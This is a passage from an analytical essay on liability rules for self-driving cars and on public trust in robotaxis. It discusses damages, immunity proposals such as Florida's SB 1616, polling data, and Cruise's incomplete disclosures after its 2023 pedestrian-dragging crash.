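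One example is a General Motors pickup truck whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame. In the 1990s, the company argued that the truck was as safe overall as most vehicles, even if side impacts were more likely to cause fires. A Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. An appeals court later overturned the verdict, so the case is better evidence of how juries respond than of what companies finally pay.

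A company may also have to pay for crashes outside the 180. Marchant and Bazzi's *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* describes a motorcyclist who hit a Cruise test car in San Francisco in 2017 after the car abandoned a lane change. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but Cruise's owner, General Motors, settled his claim. Because a self-driving car can see and react better than a person, a lawyer can argue that it should have avoided almost any collision.

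*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) makes a more political version of the argument, calling the injury industry the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Lawyers may well have an interest in the outcome, as manufacturers do. But whether liability deters safer cars depends on how large liability costs are relative to a company's revenue, and on what human drivers pay for their own crashes.

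### What fares can carry

The worked example is close to Waymo's figures, although other drivers caused many of its crashes. Spread over 271 million miles, $18 million is less than 7 cents a mile, or about 33 cents on a five-mile ride, which passengers would barely notice.

A taxi company with human drivers would owe $100 million over the same distance, or about 37 cents a mile. If both companies pay for the harm they cause, the safer one pays about 30 cents a mile less. The self-driving company would lose that advantage only if it had to pay more than $555,000 per crash, over five times as much as its rival. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment awarded 29% more against a self-driving taxi, far less than the increase needed to eliminate the advantage.

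In practice, human drivers often pay only part of the damages they owe. If each of the 1,000 crashes injured one person and nobody collected more than the $30,000 that California's minimum policy covers, human drivers would pay $30 million in total. That is still more than the safer fleet's $18 million, but the fleet's advantage is much smaller.

A very large punitive award could erase it. The $200 million award against Tesla, for example, is 11 times the fleet's total compensation bill. Marchant and Lindor's argument is most persuasive here, because a company cannot build such a large, rare and unpredictable award into its fares. However, punitive damages are meant for serious misconduct, so a careful company should face less of this risk than a reckless one.

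The argument is also stronger for private cars than for robotaxis. At the same rate, a manufacturer would have to add about $10,000 to the price of a car that will drive 150,000 miles. The buyer should save more than that in insurance premiums over the car's life, but Marchant and Lindor note that consumers undervalue products that reduce future risks. Many would buy an ordinary car because of the higher price.

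Liability also gives companies a financial reason to prevent crashes. Suppose the company could prevent 60 of its 180 crashes by spending $4 million on better software and testing. Those crashes would have cost it $6 million, so it would save $2 million overall. If the law made the company immune, the same work would still cost $4 million but save it nothing.

An early paper from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argued that ordinary product liability law would cope with self-driving cars and give manufacturers strong incentives to make them safe, and that broad statutes to protect manufacturers were unnecessary. It cited the precedent of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and saved an estimated 2,200 lives in the United States between 2008 and 2010 without overwhelming the courts. But that system only assists a driver, so it shifted far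 less responsibility to manufacturers than a robotaxi does.

Waymo's expansion to 14 cities is better evidence, because it happened without a general federal shield against injury claims. But Waymo's owner, Alphabet, can afford a year of heavy legal costs, and a start-up may not be able to. Nobody can count the companies that liability discouraged from starting. The review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) suggests there could even be a case for lowering manufacturers' liability "in the interest of saving lives". That would make sense only if liability were keeping safer cars off the road.

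### Who bears the remaining errors

Marchant and Lindor discuss several ways to protect manufacturers, mostly borrowed from other industries. None of them prevents the 180 crashes, so someone still has to bear the $18 million.

To compare the remedies, suppose each crash injures one person. The loss is $50,000 in 170 cases and $950,000 in ten. The company has a quarter of the industry's miles, and its rivals have the same crash record. It can still buy the $4 million fix, which would prevent a third of the crashes of each kind.

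| Arrangement | Company pays | Injured people lose | Fix saves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, if every claim succeeds | $18m | $0 | $6m |
| Federal rule that displaces all state claims | $0 | $18m | $0 |
| Cap of $250,000 per person | $11m | $7m | $3.7m |
| Safe harbour that covers $12m of the losses | $6m | $12m | $2m |
| No-fault fund, same levy per mile for everyone | $18m | $0 | $1.5m |
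| No-fault fund, levy based on each company's record | $18m | $0 | $6m |

Only ordinary liability and the record-based fund make the fix worth buying. Under the other arrangements, a company might still buy it to protect its reputation or because a regulator insisted. Health insurers and public programmes would also cover some of the losses in the third column, so people with no connection to the car would pay part of the bill.

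A federal safety standard does not usually block state claims. The Supreme Court has blocked them only when they would interfere with the standard's purpose. In 2000 it blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the federal standard had required airbags in only some cars. In 2011 it allowed a claim over a seat that had a lap belt but no shoulder belt, although the standard permitted seats with or without a shoulder belt. The government's new requirements for self-driving cars could therefore affect whether injured people can sue manufacturers, depending on the purpose NHTSA gives for them.

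Many states already cap damages for medical malpractice. A cap doesn't affect small claims, but it reduces compensation for the people with the worst injuries. In the example, 170 people recover their full losses, while the other ten each receive $700,000 less than they lost. A cap on punitive damages alone is easier to defend, because it limits unpredictable awards and leaves compensation intact. If the cap is too low, though, a large company might treat punitive damages as a cost of doing business.

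A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has met a specified standard. Its value depends on the standard, which regulators or industry committees have to write before they know how the next software release will fail. A company also has little financial reason to exceed the standard. Koopman and Widen want developers to follow industry safety standards, but only as one requirement among several.

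The fund resembles the one that Congress created for childhood vaccines in 1986, when it feared that lawsuits would drive suppliers out of business. Vaccines also save many people and seriously harm a few. But a manufacturer often cannot remove a vaccine's rare side effects without changing the vaccine itself, whereas a developer can correct driving software in days. The developer's incentive to fix faults therefore matters more, and a flat levy weakens it by letting a careless company pass most of its costs to its rivals. Basing the levy on each company's record would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which crashes to count.

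Marchant and Lindor concede that immunity reduces the pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. They still think it may be better to have imperfect self-driving cars sooner, since even those would be safer than human drivers. This is close to RAND's argument for early release. It was reasonable to worry in 2012 that liability would delay self-driving cars, because no company sold them yet. Now that robotaxis operate in 14 cities, legislators should want evidence that liability is holding back a safer service before they ask injured people to subsidise it.

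### Florida's failed shield

Florida legislators considered a broad form of immunity in 2026. The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) would have covered self-driving cars and also Level 2 driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot. Manufacturers and developers would not have been liable for a system's design, warnings or performance unless the injured person proved one of four things:

- a known manufacturing defect in the system's hardware directly caused the harm;
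- the system broke a federal safety standard for such systems;
- the system was operating outside its intended operating domain;
- the company committed fraud or intentionally concealed a known defect that put the person at unreasonable risk.

The injured person would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil requirement that a claim be more likely true than not. Only fraud or intentional concealment could have justified punitive damages, and a company could still have avoided them by showing that its design was state of the art.

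These exceptions leave out the most likely cause of a crash, which is software that works as its developer wrote it but drives badly. The exception for federal standards would have helped few people, because no general federal standard covers driving software. The exception for operating domains did not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, so it would have removed one of the main arguments in the Card Sound Road case, that Tesla let Autopilot work on a road it was not designed for. Under such a law, the victims would probably have had to prove fraud or concealment to collect anything from Tesla.

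The bill's exception would have given developers of self-driving cars an odd incentive to claim that their cars could handle more conditions. A developer that restricted its cars to dry roads would have been open to liability if one crashed in the rain, while a developer that declared its cars fit for all weather would have been immune for the same crash unless another exception applied.

The road worker whose leg a robotaxi broke in the earlier example might still have won his claim against the developer, because a manager had hidden test results that revealed the software's weakness. If nobody had run the tests, the worker would probably have had no claim against the developer for the same injury. A rule that makes a company less liable when it doesn't know about its defects is a poor one for a technology that depends on testing.

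The bill would have taken effect on 1 July 2026. The Florida Senate records that it died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March, before reaching either of the other two committees due to consider it.

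## Trust in the car and trust in those who answer for it

Passengers and pedestrians cannot inspect a developer's tests, so most of them rely on what a company, a regulator or a friend tells them. Some trust the cars too little, and others trust a driving system too much, as George McGee did with Autopilot.

Trust is an attitude, which John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) defines roughly as the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as getting into the car. Acceptance is willingness to use the cars or let them operate nearby. Trustworthiness is a fact about the car or the company, whether or not anybody recognises it.

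A nurse finishing a night shift may take a robotaxi because no buses are running, and be nervous all the way home. She relies on the car without trusting it much. Her neighbour may accept robotaxis on his street but never ride in one.

It also matters whom or what people trust.

| | What people trust it to do | What would justify the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Drive safely within its operating domain | Crash rates, tests, behaviour around hazards |
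| Company | Look for dangers, fix them and tell the truth about them | Complete crash reports, prompt recalls, outside checks |
| Regulator | Find out about dangers and act on them | Legal powers, expert staff, a record of using both |

The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Passengers are disappointed when a car brakes late, but only the people responsible for the car can betray them.

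### What the polls ask

Pollsters mostly ask about the car. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Only 7% answered "extremely" or "very", 16% "somewhat", 28% "not too" and 43% "not at all". The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points.

The motoring organisation AAA interviewed more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025 about their trust in self-driving cars, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) states that 13% would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

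People can expect driverless cars to become common without trusting them. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 31% of Americans thought the cars would be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018, but the share who considered them the safest option on the road fell from 18% to 13%, as James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 American adults, found that 32% were at least somewhat enthusiastic about the cars' development and 61% were not very or not at all enthusiastic.

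The trend in public attitudes is unclear. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with robotaxis but more comfortable with fully automated trains. Americans might have been warming to robotaxis by October 2026, according to *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026). The same month, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reported that the public's impression of Waymo had worsened during the year while more people were considering using it. If both changes are real, people can become more willing to ride while thinking less of the company.

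Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners are uncomfortable too, though they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

Pollsters say much less about trust in regulators. Ardary (2026) reports in *Poll* that Texans like the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. The TBD National Center, a transport research group at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 Americans and found that three in four thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. These answers could mean that people trust public bodies to set good rules, or only that they don't trust companies to operate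 without rules.

### A survey of 17 countries

The largest recent analysis, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026), used answers from 18,603 licensed drivers in 17 countries. Respondents read a description of a different kind of car, a Level 3 car, which drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. They then rated statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

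People who expected the car to be useful were the most likely to intend to use one. A rise of one standard deviation in expected usefulness went with a rise of 0.38 in intention. The figures were 0.33 for approval from people important to the respondent and 0.19 for expected enjoyment. Approval also went with expecting the car to be useful and enjoyable, and its figure rose to 0.83 when these indirect links were included. Age, gender and experience with driver assistance made little difference.

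The study is less useful on trust than its size suggests. Saravanos did not include trust in the model or report results by country. The answers are at least five years old, since other researchers published on the same respondents in 2021. Answers about usefulness, approval, enjoyment and intention also overlapped heavily, so many respondents may have been saying only that they liked the idea.

Trust in AI is also distinct from worry about it. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their attitudes to AI. The groups more worried about AI also saw more danger in local driving, but their views on whether AI would drive better than people tracked their trust in it rather than their worry.

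### People who have ridden in one

In surveys, people who have ridden in a driverless car express much more trust in the technology than others do. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of everyone else (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in the technology, 56 percentage points more than the comparison group. In the Texas researchers' survey, having ridden was the strongest predictor of comfort. Riders were about three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone, or walking, cycling or driving near such a car.

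People who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to ride in one, so Pew's figures don't show that riding wins people over. Suppose 70 people in a town of 1,000 are comfortable with driverless cars. Twenty of them take a ride, as do 30 of the other 930, and nobody changes their mind. The town now has 50 riders, 40% of them comfortable, and 950 non-riders, about 5% of them comfortable, which matches Pew's figures. Riding probably does reassure some people, but only a survey of the same people before and after their first ride could show how many.

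The number of riders is uncertain. Pew asked whether people "ever ride" in a driverless car, and 5% said yes. Gallup found that 10% had ever ridden in one. In Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's main markets, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used a driverless taxi, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Gallup's figure may be higher partly because some respondents counted rides in a friend's Tesla.

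### What Cruise left out

The Cruise crash of October 2023 is the clearest case of people losing trust in a company separately from their trust in its car. General Motors owned about 79% of Cruise, which had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022.

On the evening of 2 October, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the road. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, threw her into the next lane and fled. A driverless Cruise car then hit her. It moved forward again to pull over, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

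The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company did next and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The timeline comes from the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The crash |
| 10:04 p.m. | Cruise makes a video for journalists that ends before its car hits the woman |
| 3 October, 12:16 a.m. | Staff draft a note for reporters saying that the car stopped immediately, not knowing about the dragging |
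| 3:45 a.m. | A director tells colleagues that the car moved with the woman beneath it |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a 45-second video that shows the dragging |
| Later that day | Cruise briefs city, state and federal officials |
| 24 October | The California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permit |

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials. Its representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some employees who knew about the dragging had not told the colleagues giving the briefings, who learned of it while watching the video with officials.

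Cruise discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments that day, and sent NHTSA the full video within hours. But the DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and the company never gave journalists a correction.

Cruise's executives had good reason to object to early news stories, which left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's press release did. The executives became so intent on correcting this that they described the first collision accurately but left out the worst part of the second. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone meant to mislead the regulators.

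That finding deserves some caution because the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators, and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

### Penalties and closure

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, recalled their software and cut its staff. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, IoT World Today reported. Three penalties followed that year:

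- California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.
- Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The admission is much worse for the company than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it, but kept working on driver assistance for private cars.

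### The crash or the account

All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told officials or left out. Cruise settled separately with the injured woman over the crash itself, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports.

It is harder to tell how far distrust of the car, rather than of the company, led to the loss of Cruise's permit. The DMV said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It let the cars run for three weeks after the crash, but this does not show how much the withheld account mattered, because news of the dragging also revealed a dangerous fault. Quinn Emanuel's description of the suspension as the "direct result" of a self-inflicted wound seems too strong, since a car that drives off with a person underneath it would have worried the regulator even if the company had been honest.

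California let Waymo's cars continue in cities after a fault involving closed freeway lanes, which gives some idea of what candour might have saved. Waymo had described the fault in federal filings, but the cases are not a close match because nobody had been hurt in Waymo's. Even so, a regulator can restrict just the dangerous part of a service if it believes the company's account, but otherwise it has little basis for deciding which part is safe.

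Money was a third reason the service ended. General Motors might have given up on robotaxis anyway, although more than a year without its main market cannot have helped Cruise catch up with Waymo.

The effect on the general public looks small. AAA found that 68% of American drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in January 2023, before the crash, and 66% a year later. These figures are national, and opinion in San Francisco may have changed more. Cruise lost the most trust among the few officials who could take its cars off the road.

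### Whether a fuller account protects trust

Supporters of the sociotechnical framing could draw a general lesson from Cruise:

1. Most people judge self-driving cars by what others tell them.
2. Accounts that leave out remote support and known limits lead people to expect too much.
3. A failure feels less like a betrayal to people who knew it could happen.
4. So companies will keep more trust if they describe the people and limits behind the car as well as the car.

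Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, similarly told Nusca that companies could earn more trust by being open about the technology's limitations, including the role of remote staff, instead of treating it as finished. "Under-promising and over-delivering always wins," he said. His opinion is informed, but he offered no data for it.

Premise 1 must be largely true while nine in ten Americans have never ridden in a driverless car. The importance of other people's approval in the 17-country survey is also consistent with it. The premise is less true where the cars are common, because people there can see for themselves what the cars can't do, for example when they are stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

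Premise 2 is plausible for remote support. An empty driver's seat suggests that nobody is helping, and the public learned from the New York Times in November 2023, rather than from Cruise, that staff intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars had remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Both figures could be accurate, since many short interventions take up little time, but Cruise had not given passengers either figure in advance.

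It is less clear that people expect too much of self-driving cars. Most of Pew's respondents would be uncomfortable riding in one, so they don't seem to trust the cars blindly. The participants who blamed the machine more also expected more mistakes from it, which suggests that people may predict failures and still be angry when they happen. The claim that people expect too much fits enthusiasts and regular passengers better than the public as a whole.

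No published experiment seems to have compared trust between people who are told about remote support and people who are not. Telling people could raise or lower their trust. Three in four respondents to the Texas researchers' survey wanted to be able to take control manually if something went wrong, so knowing that a human is in the background might reassure them. They might be less reassured to learn that the human is in another state and oversees several other cars, or that one such worker told a car it could pass a stopped school bus.

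The vaccine experiment gives some support to premise 3. People in it reacted strongly to harm from something meant to protect them, so a company that promises less protection should provoke a weaker reaction. But the premise leaves out what the company does after its disclosure. Waymo told regulators exactly how its cars misread closed lanes, and the later incidents looked worse because it had known. When a company admits a fault, people expect it to fix the fault or keep its cars away from the danger. A warning to passengers also does nothing for a road worker, who never agreed to the risk.

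The conclusion is therefore only partly right. A fuller account probably protects a company's reputation for honesty, provided the company acts on what it discloses, but that does not necessarily mean people will be more willing to ride.

### What candour might cost

Candour about a self-driving car's weaknesses could put people off a car that would save lives. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that awareness of self-driving cars was growing but confidence had not kept pace. Yet understanding had improved, according to JD Power's *Press Room* (2026), with 58% of consumers answering correctly about the cars. Knowing what a self-driving car is differs from knowing its weaknesses, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that information alone builds trust.

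Suppose a robotaxi company would drive 100 million miles next year, but would lose 5% of its rides if it published a frank notice about remote support and known faults. At Waymo's published rates, human drivers have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars, so moving those five million miles to human drivers would cause about 16 more injury crashes. Those crashes would harm people who had gained nothing from the notice.

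If the company says nothing, a scandal like Cruise's might close it for the year. Losing all 100 million miles would mean about 310 more injury crashes. Since candour would lose 5% of rides, silence causes more injuries on average if the chance of a scandal is above 5%. This threshold doesn't depend on the crash rates, as long as the robotaxis are safer. If candour lost half the rides, the threshold would be 50%.

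Nobody knows either percentage. The calculation also treats passengers' trust as a means of filling cars, but people who choose a ride because a company hid its faults have not really accepted the risk. Regulators are a simpler case, because telling them everything does not directly reduce the number of rides, and they need the facts to decide which cars should be on the road.

### Apologies after a failure

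There is also no direct evidence on how apologizing, explaining or accepting some of the blame changes trust after a robotaxi crash. The closest experiments are about other failures.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people an interview with a job applicant who was accused of getting a client's taxes wrong. When the accusation was incompetence, an apology restored more trust than a denial. When it was dishonesty, a denial worked better, perhaps because people will forgive a mistake but take one lie as a sign of character. However, an apology worked better if evidence of guilt emerged later.

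Cruise faced accusations of both incompetence and dishonesty. The dragging was a failure of competence, for which a prompt and complete apology might have worked. The accusation of dishonesty arose because Cruise left the dragging out of its account, even though the company's own video showed it.

The timing of an apology may matter too. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had people follow a robot through a simulated building. An apology right after the robot had guided them badly did little, but one given when it next asked them to follow, during an emergency, made them more willing to do so. A robotaxi company might likewise do better to explain a repair when a customer books the next ride, though a simulated robot taking a wrong turn is very different from a car injuring somebody.

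Cruise eventually accepted blame, admitting in January 2024 that it had fallen short of what regulators and local communities could fairly expect, IoT World Today reported. By then it had no driverless cars carrying passengers, so nobody could see whether the admission would have brought passengers back.
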